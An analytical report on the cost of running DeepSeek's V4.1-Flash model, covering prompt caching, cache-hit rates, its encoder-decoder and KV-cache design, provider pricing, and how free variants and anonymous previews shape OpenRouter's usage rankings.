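DeepSeek discounts cached input by 98 percent. OpenAI advertises discounts of up to 95 percent, and Zhu and colleagues put the usual discount at roughly 90 percent. When DeepSeek introduced its disk cache in August 2024, it charged $0.014 per million cached tokens (DeepSeek, 2024), nearly five times the current off-peak price.

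At off-peak rates, the 50-turn session costs the following, on the assumption that every repeated token is a cache hit:

| | Tokens | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | 1.8 cents | 1.8 cents |
| Repeated input | 3,332,000 | 1.0 cent | 50.0 cents |
| Output | 25,000 | 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Total | 3,475,000 | 4.3 cents | 53.3 cents |

Caching makes the session more than twelve times cheaper. The repeated input is 96 percent of the tokens, so it would raise a model's OpenRouter ranking more than any other part of the session, but with caching it costs the developer one cent, less than a quarter of the bill. At peak hours the session's total cost doubles, to about 9 cents with caching and $1.07 without.

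The same session would have cost 6.6 cents with the previous model. More than half of the saving comes from the lower price of cached input. DeepSeek said in its launch notice that cache-hit charges are often a large share of what agents cost, and attributed its lower prices to a more efficient architecture with a smaller KV cache.

The 4.3-cent estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that all repeated input hits the cache. But it also counts 24,500 tokens that the model wrote in earlier turns as new input. DeepSeek saves its cache after the model's output, so it should charge for these as cached tokens, which would lower the total by about a third of a cent.

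### How often the cache works

In the TraceLab logs, 95.7 percent of prompt tokens came from a cache, close to the 96.6 percent in the example. But the agents' providers still had to process 3.8 times as many tokens because of cache misses as they did for new text.

Most misses happened when a person took a break. *TokTier* (2026) used the same logs to calculate how much of a prompt came from the cache after pauses of different lengths:

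| Pause before the call | Average share of the prompt from the cache |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 96% |
| 1–5 minutes | 93% |
| 5–15 minutes | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 58% |
| Over an hour | 17% |

An agent working on its own rarely pauses for long, but if a developer goes to lunch, Anthropic's or OpenAI's service may have to read the whole conversation again when they return. DeepSeek says it keeps unused text for hours or days, so a lunch break should be less likely to cause a reread there.

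On 1 December, OpenRouter listed the average price customers had paid each provider of V4.1-Flash's launch version, along with an unlabelled percentage that can only be the cache-hit rate. One provider charged $0.30 for new input and $0.006 for cached input. With 91.3 percent of tokens at the lower price, the average comes to just under $0.032, which matches the listed figure.

Most of the larger providers had cache hit rates between 84 and 96 percent. The average, weighted by each provider's share of tokens, was about 90 percent. At that rate, the example session would cost 7.6 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which is nearly twice the price with perfect caching but a seventh of the price without caching.

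Around 90 percent of the input tokens sent to the launch version were text that the same provider had already processed. One would expect that rate if agents dominated the traffic, although long chats and apps that send many questions about the same document would also produce repeats.

Caching cuts the cost in the example by 92 percent if it works perfectly and by 86 percent with a hit rate of 90 percent. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks and found smaller savings, of 41 to 80 percent. DeepSeek's bigger discount probably explains part of the difference.

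### Prompt tokens for each completion token

In the example, the model reads 138 tokens for every token it writes. Measured ratios vary enormously.

At the end of 2025, a16z reported that the average request on OpenRouter had over 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 completion tokens, a ratio of roughly 15 to 1. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 prompt tokens. The TraceLab sessions, which consist entirely of agent work, had 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, a ratio of 294 to 1.

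*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives figures for an older DeepSeek model, V3.2, which had to find mistakes in the records of other agents' work. Its ratio of input to output tokens was 44 to 1 inside Claude Code and 63 to 1 inside Codex. Without either program, the ratio was 70 to 1 because the records were long and the answers short, so a high ratio doesn't prove that an agent was involved. The model did use five times as many tokens in total inside Claude Code as it did on its own.

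At the other extreme, *Tokenomics* (2026) studied ChatDev, a system in which several agents design, write and review software together. Across 30 tasks with a GPT-5 model, input made up only 53.9 percent of the tokens. *Tokenomics* gives the ratio of input to output as about 2 to 1, but it counts reasoning separately. OpenRouter includes reasoning in completion tokens, which would make the ratio close to 1.2 to 1.

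| Traffic | Prompt tokens per completion token |
|---|---|
| ChatDev, 30 tasks (*Tokenomics*) | 1.2 |
| All of OpenRouter, late 2025 (a16z) | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in Claude Code (*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*) | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in Codex (*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*) | 63 |
| The 50-turn example | 138 |
| Daily use of Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | 294 |

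The logs from daily use most closely match the coding agents that send traffic to V4.1-Flash, but they come from only 43 developers, all in the researchers' own circle.

### The apps that send the traffic

OpenRouter lists the apps that send the most tokens to each model. It counts an app's tokens the same way it counts a model's. The table combines the list for the launch version on 23 November with the list for all models on 24 November.

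| App | What it is | Tokens to V4.1-Flash, launch version | Tokens to all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | General-purpose agent | 10.3 trillion | 52.9 trillion |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | 4.83 trillion | 46.6 trillion |
| pi | Coding agent | 3.59 trillion | 18.3 trillion |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek's own agent program | 2.38 trillion | not in the top four |
| Proto Agent | Business assistant | 1.97 trillion | not in the top four |
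| Kilo Code | Coding agent | not in the top five | 22.9 trillion |

OpenRouter doesn't state the period for either set of numbers, but both probably cover about a month. The totals on the model page can't be weekly, because the five apps add up to 23.1 trillion tokens and the launch version processed only 15.4 trillion in the week to 22 November. OpenRouter's documentation, however, describes the lists on model pages as weekly rankings. The evidence is stronger for the list of all models, where Hermes Agent's 52.9 trillion tokens are about four times the 13 trillion DoNews gave for one week of November. OpenRouter also has lists by category, where Hermes Agent's 1.75 trillion tokens would fit a single day.

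If the period is a month, the five apps sent a little over a third of the launch version's tokens, and Hermes Agent alone sent about a sixth. The rest of the traffic came from smaller apps and from developers whose requests don't include the web address OpenRouter needs to identify an app. That unidentified traffic could come from any kind of software.

All five named apps are agents. Hermes Agent can also run scheduled jobs and start other agents to help, so it can keep using tokens while its owner is asleep. Claude Code is a more surprising entry because Anthropic sells its own models, but developers can connect it to models from other companies.

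On the day the 1017 snapshot was released, OpenRouter's early list of apps using it showed 138 million tokens for an app called omp and 101 million for the coding agent Cline. These counts cover a few hours at most and are tiny next to the 33.6 trillion tokens of the following full week. The launch version's list is a better guide to who uses the model, as long as the same apps moved to the snapshot.

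### OpenRouter's study of agent traffic

In June, OpenRouter tried to measure how much of DeepSeek's growth came from agents. Its *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* (2026) covers more than 450 trillion tokens from 1 January to 14 June. It sorts traffic by API key, the password-like code that identifies a customer's software. It scores each key on seven signals, including how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how much time passes between requests, then uses the score to classify the key as agentic, human or mixed.

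By this method, agents overtook people in total tokens around 1 February. DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from just under 10 percent to 5 percent as agent use grew rapidly in February and March. DeepSeek released the V4 models in late April, and its share was nearly 20 percent by the start of June. OpenRouter attributes most of that gain to agents. By the end of May, V4-Flash was processing 70 percent of the agent tokens that went to DeepSeek, while many of the people who used DeepSeek directly had stayed with the older V3.2.

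The study also found that an agent's request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a person's. Bai and colleagues found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. The figures aren't directly comparable because OpenRouter compares single requests, while Bai and colleagues compare whole tasks, for which an agent makes dozens of requests.

OpenRouter names only some of the seven signals and doesn't publish their weights, so outsiders can't check how it separates agents from people. It also assigns all of a key's traffic to one group. If a company used the same key for a chatbot and a coding agent, OpenRouter would count all of that traffic under whichever pattern dominates. Since agents use so many more tokens, this could shift the totals substantially in either direction.

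The study ended three months before DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, but the newer model's list of apps and 90 percent cache-hit rate both suggest that agents send most of its tokens. If all 33.6 trillion tokens from 19 to 25 October had come from sessions like the 50-turn example, they would represent about 9.7 million sessions and only about 1.1 trillion tokens of non-repeated text.

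## How V4.1-Flash makes long inputs cheap to process

DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash for work like the 50-turn session, in which a model reads far more than it writes. The model uses half as many parameters to read a token as to write one, and it stores what it has read in about a quarter of the memory that V4-Flash needed. Most figures for these savings come from DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Others have measured reading speed, memory use and hardware costs and also found gains, though some are smaller than the design alone would suggest.

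### A large model that uses few of its parameters

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. Each of its 40 layers has one expert that processes every token and 384 others. A router in each layer scores those 384 and picks six for each token.

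The backbone, which is the main model without its add-ons, has 552 billion parameters. By the dimensions DeepSeek gives, about 545 billion of them are in the experts. DeepInfra, one of the model's providers, reproduces DeepSeek's model card, which compares the new model with the older ones:

| Model | Backbone parameters | Active per token read | Active per token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 13 billion |
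| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion | 16 billion |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 49 billion |

The number of active parameters is a rough guide to the computation needed per token. By that measure, V4.1-Flash uses 38 percent less computation than V4-Flash for each token it reads and 23 percent more for each token it writes. It uses less overall if it reads more than 0.6 new tokens for every token it writes, and agents read far more than that. In the 50-turn session, it would use about 28 percent less computation with perfect caching. With a cache-hit rate of 90 percent, it would have more text to process, and the saving would rise to 34 percent. These estimates leave out attention, the computation that relates each token to earlier ones.

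Mixture-of-experts reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert may be needed for the next token and a provider has to keep all of them loaded. The model's files take up 511 GB, according to *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM. The model fits on four Nvidia H200 chips if part of it sits in the server's ordinary memory. That hardware costs the same whether it serves one customer or hundreds, so the price per token can only be low if a provider has enough traffic to keep the chips busy.

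### Reading with half the layers

In an ordinary model, every prompt token has to go through every layer. Each layer attends to earlier tokens using its own keys and values, which it computes from the previous layer's output for each token. So to get the keys and values for layer 40, the model first has to run layers 1 to 39.

DeepSeek's Causal Encoder-Decoder avoids this for the upper half of the stack:

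1. The first 20 layers, called the encoder, read the new part of the prompt. "Causal" means that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.
2. The model multiplies the encoder's final states by a learned matrix. This gives it the keys and values through which the other 20 layers, the decoder, will look back over the whole prompt. DeepSeek calls them the decoder's global KV.
3. The model runs only the last 128 tokens of the prompt through the decoder.
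4. To write, the model runs each new token through all 40 layers.

DeepSeek based the design on YOCO ("You Only Cache Once"), a 2024 architecture in which the upper half of the layers uses a cache made by the lower half.

The third step is necessary because every layer also has a sliding window, an uncompressed record of the latest 128 tokens, and calculates the window's keys and values from its own states. The decoder therefore needs to process some of the prompt before it can write. Calculating the windows exactly would require processing 2,560 tokens, because each of the 20 layers reaches 128 tokens further back. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn would have to process more than all its new text. DeepSeek processes only the last 128 tokens and accepts slightly inaccurate windows, a shortcut it calls bounded replay.

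With this shortcut, the layer work for N new tokens, as a share of what it would be if every token went through all 40 layers, is:

(20 × N + 20 × 128) / (40 × N) = 1/2 + 64/N

The share is 53 percent for a turn with 2,000 new tokens and 50.3 percent for a starting prompt of 20,000 tokens. The saving doesn't apply to writing, because every token the model writes still goes through the whole stack.

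LMSYS (2026), the group behind the server program SGLang, measured how fast SGLang reads prompts with and without the decoder shortcut. For batches of eight 8,000-token prompts, the shortcut made reading 1.56 times as fast on eight H200 chips and 1.37 times as fast on four of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The formula gives a factor of nearly 2, so part of the reading time presumably goes to work that the shortcut does not reduce, such as moving data between chips.

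LMSYS also tested whether the shortcut makes the answers less accurate. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the model got 453 of 480 answers right both with and without the shortcut. Competition questions are short, so this is weak evidence of how the shortcut affects an agent with 100,000 tokens of history. DeepSeek found a negligible effect in its own tests and simulated the shortcut during the later stages of training, but it warns that the approximation could still cause errors in situations it has not tested.

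### 890 bytes per token

DeepSeek says the part of the KV cache that covers the whole text takes up 890 bytes per token, and calculating the size from the dimensions in its technical report gives exactly that number.

The cache consists of entries. Each has a main part of 512 numbers, which the model reads when it looks back, and an index key of 128 numbers, which helps it decide whether the entry is worth reading. The model stores these numbers in four bits each, with a one-byte scale factor for every small group of them:

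| Part of an entry | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Main part | 512 × 4 bits | 256 |
| Its scale factors | 512 ÷ 16 | 32 |
| Index key | 128 × 4 bits | 64 |
| Its scale factors | 128 ÷ 32 | 4 |
| Whole entry | | 356 |

Only four of the 40 layers store their own entries. Three are in the encoder, and each merges every two tokens into one entry. The fourth, the first layer of the decoder, stores one entry per token. That makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token, or 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

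A million tokens therefore take about 0.9 GB, compared with roughly 3.6 GB for V4-Flash. The 118,000 tokens at the end of the 50-turn session take 105 MB instead of about 420 MB. The cache is still over 200 times as large as the text, since a token of English is about four letters.

V4-Flash's cache was already small. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, at a million tokens it was 7 percent of the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, which would put V4.1-Flash's at about 2 percent. The latest reduction comes mainly from storing the main part of each cache entry in four-bit numbers instead of eight-bit ones, which nearly halves it, and from sharing entries between layers. V4.1-Flash compresses the text itself less than V4 did. It merges at most 2 tokens into an entry, whereas V4 merged 4 or 128, depending on the layer.

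The active part of the cache has to fit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, expensive memory next to the processor. So with a smaller cache, a chip can work on more conversations at once and spread its cost over more customers. In vLLM's H200 setup, each chip has 38.5 GiB left for the cache, enough for about 20 million tokens, or about 170 conversations of 118,000 tokens each.

That is about 2,000 bytes per token, more than twice DeepSeek's figure. One likely reason is that vLLM stores the cache in eight-bit numbers, as the guide specifies for some newer Nvidia chips. The 2,000 bytes may also include memory for the sliding windows. A provider that doesn't use DeepSeek's software may therefore get only part of the saving.

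### Choosing which text to look back at

Even a small cache could take a long time to read if every layer read all of it for every new token, so DeepSeek limits what each layer reads with a method called Compressed Sparse Attention 2. For each token, a small component called the indexer compares the token with the stored index keys and picks the 512 highest-scoring entries. The layer then reads only those entries and its 128-token window.

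Most layers also borrow from earlier ones. DeepSeek assigns each layer a fixed role:

| Role | Layers | Stored entries | Selection of 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window only | 2 | none | none |
| Full | 4 | its own | its own |
| Reindex | 4 | from an earlier layer | its own |
| Reuse | 30 | from an earlier layer | from an earlier layer |

Only eight layers score positions in the text, and five of them are in the decoder. The first of these five layers scores every position and selects up to 16,384 of them. The other four score only the selected positions. For a text of a million tokens, the decoder therefore scores about 1.07 million positions for each token it writes, instead of the 5 million it would score if all five layers searched the full text.

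DeepSeek calculates that the computation for each token the model writes rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. For this figure, DeepSeek counted arithmetic operations, giving less weight to low-precision ones, rather than measuring speed.

The indexer may leave out an entry that the model needs, and DeepSeek lists such selection errors among the design's possible weaknesses. In DeepSeek's test of the untuned base models on LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. V4.1-Flash therefore shows no sign of harm compared with V4-Flash, but it is nearly twice as large and had better training data, which could hide the effect of selection errors.

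### A quarter of the fast memory, an eighth of the disk

When an agent pauses to run a test or wait for its user, the provider can move the conversation's cache from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to a solid-state disk (SSD). DeepSeek (2026) announced at launch that V4.1-Flash's cache needs a quarter as much HBM and an eighth as much SSD storage as V4-Flash's.

The disk saving is twice as large because DeepSeek also stopped saving the sliding windows. With V4, it saved a copy of the windows at the end of each prompt and another at the end of each reply. A window covers only 128 tokens, but every layer has one and none of them are compressed. In conversations with many short turns, the copies added up, and they took nearly half of the disk space. Without them, about half of the data remains, and the new cache format reduces that half to a quarter of its size:

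1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

DeepSeek now keeps the encoder's windows in ordinary server memory for a few minutes, using 10 percent of the memory in each machine. It had found that an agent either reuses a window within minutes or never does, while the rest of the cache can be useful much later. If a window has expired, the model makes an approximate new one by reprocessing the last 128 tokens of the cached text.

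The rest of the cache stays on disk for at least 72 hours, which is a firmer commitment than the one in DeepSeek's caching guide for customers. The one-eighth figure depends on DeepSeek's traffic. A service whose users send fewer, longer turns would have had fewer windows on disk to begin with, so it would save less.

### The Engram memory and the draft head

V4.1-Flash has two large additions outside the backbone. One, Engram, is a set of lookup tables with 196 billion parameters. At two points in the encoder, the model takes the latest two, three and four tokens, converts each sequence into row numbers with a fixed formula, and retrieves those rows. DeepSeek added Engram so that the model can look up what it has learned about a common phrase instead of working it out in its layers.

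Engram requires few computing resources for its size. For each token, the model retrieves 48 rows of 256 numbers, or about 12,000 numbers out of 196 billion. The choice of rows depends only on the text, so the server can keep the tables in ordinary memory instead of HBM and fetch the rows ahead of time. DeepSeek added Engram to make the model more capable, and none of its headline efficiency figures measures Engram's contribution separately.

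The other addition, DSpark, is a draft head that speeds up text generation. A model normally generates one token at a time, and the chip loads the active parameters from memory for each one. DSpark uses three small layers to guess the next five tokens together. The full model then checks the guesses in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. DSpark also estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted, so a busy server can check fewer of them.

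The time saved depends on how predictable the text is. One benchmark setup in vLLM's guide fixes the average at 3.51 tokens per pass rather than measuring it on real traffic. Artificial Analysis measured the whole model at 209 output tokens per second, and OpenRouter showed 150 for the snapshot on its release day, but neither figure isolates DSpark's effect.

### What the October update changed

According to vLLM's guide, V4.1-Flash-1017 differs from the launch version only in its weights, which are the values of the model's parameters. DeepSeek kept the architecture, configuration, tokenizer and prompt format. Because the tokenizer is the same, a given text has the same number of tokens in both versions, so it is reasonable to add their token totals for the V4.1-Flash line.

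DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) confirms that the price and the way of calling the model stayed the same. DeepSeek reports, without giving numbers, that the new version finishes tasks faster and with shorter outputs. It says it tuned the model for its own agent program and for Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy. It also reports higher test scores, including a rise from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although it used different agent programs for the two results.

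Processing a token should take the same computing resources in both versions, though vLLM's developers have measured only the launch version. If the outputs did get shorter, a typical task now uses slightly fewer tokens, and the extra tokens in late October came from more or larger tasks.

### What the model costs to run

The best outside evidence on costs comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that runs open models on different chips and estimates the hardware cost per million tokens. Its AgentX test replays real coding-agent sessions. In the runs with DeepSeek's V4 models, half of the requests had more than 88,000 input tokens, while the median output was 413 tokens, according to the firm's *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

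The table combines two versions of SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, from September and November. The ranges cover different chips, and the speeds are the rates at which each user receives text. For V4-Pro and Qwen3.5 in September, one end of the range is the cost on Nvidia's B200, calculated from the percentage differences in cost SemiAnalysis found between it and other chips. The November figures cover only chips with a result from 30 to 60 days earlier for comparison. A dash means there is no figure for that model.

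| Model | September, at 50 tokens per second | November, at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | $0.004–0.015 | $0.001–0.003 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.007–0.018 | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | $0.006–0.019 | $0.007 |
| GLM 5.2/5.3 | $0.024 | $0.028–0.030 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.038–0.114 | – |

On Nvidia's B300 chip, V4.1-Flash was by far the cheapest of the three models with November figures, even though its backbone is larger than Qwen3.5's. Better software probably caused much of the fall in cost since September. SemiAnalysis found that costs on both the B300 and the GB300 were 56 percent lower than on 2 October, on the same hardware.

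The costs are low because most of the tokens come from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a very large owner. To reach $0.001 per million tokens, one chip would have to handle about 2.3 billion tokens an hour, far more than it could process from scratch.

If the traffic on OpenRouter resembled AgentX, the 33.6 trillion tokens of 19 to 25 October would have taken about $34,000 to $101,000 of chip time at November's costs. This estimate is rough because SemiAnalysis rounds to a tenth of a cent. The real cost was probably higher, because SemiAnalysis assumes the low hardware costs of the largest cloud companies and a real service has quiet hours when its chips bring in no revenue. Some of the AMD runs also used the fixed setting of 3.51 tokens per pass, and the draft head may do worse in practice.

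### How far list prices follow costs

At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the 50-turn session comes to about $0.012 per million tokens with perfect caching, which is 4 to 12 times SemiAnalysis' November cost estimates. This suggests that DeepSeek could sell V4.1-Flash this cheaply without losing money on each request. The difference is not all profit, because DeepSeek also has to pay for staff, research and spare capacity. It may also use different chips from those in the estimates.

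The pattern of DeepSeek's price cuts fits its explanation that the new architecture is cheaper to run. Compared with V4-Flash's off-peak prices, cached input fell by 57 percent, new input by 32 percent and output by 9 percent. The technical savings follow the same order. The cache shrank most, processing new input takes less computation, and generating output now uses more active parameters. Running costs don't explain the doubled prices at peak hours, which DeepSeek charges to balance demand.

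Independent providers are a useful check because they run the same open weights and have to cover their own costs. The table shows what the 50-turn session would cost at some of them if every repeated token came from the cache, based on the prices OpenRouter listed for the launch version on 23 November. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Provider | New input | Cached input | Output | 50-turn session |
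|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | $0.022 | $0.004 | $0.40 | 2.6 cents |
| Relace | $0.006 | $0.005 | $0.50 | 3.0 cents |
| CoreWeave | $0.13 | $0.002 | $0.65 | 3.8 cents |
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.0042 | $0.42 | 4.1 cents |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 4.3 cents |
| Together | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 8.5 cents |
| Google | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.20 | 16.5 cents |
| Mancer 2 | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.75 | 20.9 cents |

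The most expensive provider charges eight times as much as the cheapest for the same work, mainly because their prices for cached input differ. Google and Together charge the same for new input and output, but the session costs nearly twice as much at Google.

Many providers seem to have copied DeepSeek's prices instead of setting their own based on costs. Nine of them, including Google, Together and Baidu, charged exactly DeepSeek's peak prices of $0.30 for new input and $1.20 for output. Four more advertised discounts of 30 to 51 percent off those prices. Providers' speeds vary too much for the matching prices to reflect equal costs. At the same price, Together generated 227 tokens per second and SiliconFlow generated 48.

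Competition has since lowered some prices. DeepInfra initially matched DeepSeek's peak prices for new input and output, and charged $0.06 per million cached tokens. By 23 November it had cut its price for new input by about half, for output by two thirds and for cached input by 93 percent. A session then cost almost the same at DeepInfra or CoreWeave as at DeepSeek's off-peak rates. Because several companies can offer the model at about 4 cents a session, it is less likely that DeepSeek depends on a subsidy to do so. The lowest prices, at Morph and Relace, are harder to interpret because a provider may sell below cost for a while to attract customers.

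## How free access and anonymous previews affect the ranking

Some models on OpenRouter are free, and a free token counts as much toward the ranking as a paid one. MiniMax M3.1 Flash came third in the week of 19 to 25 October while it was free and fell to eighth when the free offer ended. V4.1-Flash-1017 was cheap, but there is no sign that it was ever free on OpenRouter.

### Free variants in the ranking

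A free variant is the same model offered at no charge under a second name ending in ":free". OpenRouter limits how often developers can call free variants, according to its page for one of them, *MiniMax M3*. For an older DeepSeek model, the limit is 200 requests a day, or 1,000 for anyone who has ever bought $10 of credit, according to fremodel's directory entry *DeepSeek V4 Flash (free)*.

OpenRouter ranks each variant separately, so M3.1 Flash appeared twice in late October. In the seven days to 26 October, OpenRouter counted 12.6 trillion tokens for the free variant and 1.47 trillion for the paid one, which was too few for the top ten. Without the free variant, the top five that week would have included an American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

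American companies also offer models for free. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) was eighth in the same table with 5.49 trillion tokens, 18 percent more than the week before. It processed 24.8 trillion tokens over thirty days, so its place did not depend on a brief launch offer. The two free entries together accounted for about 15 percent of the top ten's tokens.

The "(free)" label does not cover all free use. Anonymous previews are free but don't carry it. StepFun's Step 5 Preview also had a limited free period, according to DoNews, but OpenRouter's October tables list it without the label.

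### MiniMax M3.1 Flash before and after the free period

Developers had been using M3.1 Flash for almost four weeks before it entered the ranking as a new model. EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026) dates its first appearance on OpenRouter to 23 September, when it was offered free and anonymously as Space Bunny Alpha. MiniMax revealed the model's real name on 19 October and set a price, but a free variant stayed on OpenRouter for about another week.

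According to OpenRouter, Space Bunny Alpha processed 46.9 trillion tokens in the thirty days to 26 October, 375 percent more than in the previous thirty days. That implies about 9.9 trillion tokens in the earlier period, which included only the model's first four days.

| Period | Entry in the ranking | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| 23–26 September | Space Bunny Alpha, free | 2.5 trillion |
| 27 September–18 October | Space Bunny Alpha, free | 2.1 trillion |
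| 19–25 October | MiniMax M3.1 Flash (free) | 2.0 trillion |
| 26 October–1 November | MiniMax M3.1 Flash, paid | 0.9 trillion |

The second row is based on the assumption that the preview's traffic stopped when MiniMax named the model. If it did, the new name barely changed usage, but the price reduced it by more than half.

The switch probably came around 26 October. On that day the paid variant's usage doubled to 678 billion tokens, and the free variant was no longer in the daily top ten, so it must have processed fewer than 625 billion.

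The model processed 6.23 trillion tokens in its first paid week, compared with 13.7 trillion for the free variant the week before. DoNews correctly reports a fall of about 55 percent, but the article's summary says that more than half of the usage stayed. The share was actually 45 percent, or about 43 percent if the earlier week includes the 0.8 to 0.9 trillion tokens that developers were already paying for.

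Both percentages measure tokens, not users, so the same drop in usage could mean that few users left or that most did. If 100 of the free model's 1,000 users ran agents that accounted for 55 percent of the tokens, usage would fall by 55 percent when only those 100 left. It would fall just as much if 100 heavy users accounted for 45 percent of the tokens and the other 900 users left. OpenRouter publishes no user counts that could distinguish these cases.

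Some developers who left OpenRouter may also have kept using the model. MiniMax sells it directly and published the weights on 23 October, so anyone with the hardware could run it. According to *MiniMax M3.1 Flash开源* (2026), a brief in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), MiniMax said users had processed more than 100 trillion tokens within 72 hours of the launch. That is about seven times what OpenRouter recorded for the model in a week.

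Paying customers who never used the free variant complicate the comparison in the other direction. *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed five providers that were charging for the model on 23 October, while the free variant was still running. Their customers may have skipped the free variant, perhaps because they needed more requests than its limits allowed.

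One week is also a short period for judging a model's usage. Step 5 Preview's usage fell about 70 percent in one week and rose 72 percent the next, which left it at roughly half its earlier level. DoNews suggests that some users from the model's free period may have stayed on as paying customers.

V4.1-Flash was a cheaper alternative for developers who left M3.1 Flash. MiniMax charges $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 for output, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash, but its price for cached input is $0.015, five times DeepSeek's. The 50-turn agent session would therefore cost 8.3 cents with M3.1 Flash and 4.3 cents with V4.1-Flash. How many people switched for that reason is unknown.

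### Anonymous previews

In an anonymous preview, a company lets developers use a model for free under a code name before it announces the model. OpenRouter opened the first such preview to all its users in April 2025, with a model called Quasar Alpha. OpenRouter warned in its announcement, *“Stealth” model* (2025), that it and the unnamed laboratory would log every prompt and reply.

Chinese companies have used these previews heavily this year. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, lists early versions of models from Z.ai, Xiaomi and Ant Group that ran on OpenRouter between February and April. It also says that OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have used similar methods. According to Robo Rhythms' blog post *Owl Alpha Review* (2026), a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran as Polaris Alpha, and one of xAI's Grok 4.1 ran as Sherlock Alpha.

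DoNews compares the results of three Chinese previews:

| Code name | Start | Maker and model | Maker revealed | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl Alpha | 28 April | Meituan, LongCat-2.0 | end of June | outside the top twenty |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Z.ai, GLM 5.3 Flash | late August | second in the week to 1 November |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash | 19 October | third while free, eighth when paid |

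LongCat-2.0 left the weekly ranking as soon as Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, revealed its name. DoNews points out that Meituan uses its AI mainly in its own businesses and does not treat OpenRouter as a main sales channel, so the drop may be a poor measure of the model's quality.

Ox Alpha had an unusually generous free allowance, which *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts at 100 trillion tokens a day for a week. Z.ai then confirmed that the model was GLM 5.3 Flash and released its weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two months later, developers were still using it heavily, at 50.7 trillion tokens in thirty days, although that was 13 percent less than in the previous thirty. DoNews cautions that the ranking does not show how much of this demand came from the preview. Some customers may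 have found the model after its release and chosen it because it was cheap.

The maker gets publicity, test data and sometimes training data. 极客公园 argues that many Chinese companies are known abroad but little used, and that a mysterious free model tempts developers who would ignore the company's name. Guessing the maker then becomes part of the publicity. The Chinese business news site 财经网 reported in *MiniMax 最新模型 M3.1-Flash-Preview 上线* (2026) that when Space Bunny Alpha topped the daily charts in September, developers compared its token counts with those of known models and found that they matched MiniMax's. On 28 September, while Space Bunny was still officially anonymous, MiniMax opened a public test of M3.1-Flash-Preview under its own name.

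MiniMax later opened its launch announcement by claiming that Space Bunny had processed more than 200 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's figures account for about 57 trillion of these. The rest came through other services, such as the coding platform OpenCode.

Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), developers get free access to a capable model in return for "User Content", meaning prompts and replies. If a model's listing mentions training, the maker may keep all of this content and train on it. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code and forbids makers from working out who the user is. The agreement also bans health and financial information, which keeps some ordinary business work out of the previews.

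Providers of anonymous preview models differ in how they handle user data. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that Ox Alpha's unnamed provider kept every prompt. In November, OpenRouter's *Stealth* page listed Crouton Alpha, whose provider may keep prompts and replies but does not train on them.

OpenRouter gets a licence to use the same content to improve its own service, and presumably gains new customers too. It does not add a preview's tokens to the maker's later total. At the end of October, Space Bunny Alpha was still third in the thirty-day table, listed separately with "stealth" as its author.

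### What V4.1-Flash-1017 cost on OpenRouter

OpenRouter listed V4.1-Flash-1017 at DeepSeek's undiscounted off-peak price on 17 October, the day the model was released. No free variant appears in the rankings of 27 October or in OpenRouter's list of DeepSeek models from 23 November. A short free offer between those dates is possible, but DoNews, which covers free periods closely, mentions none.

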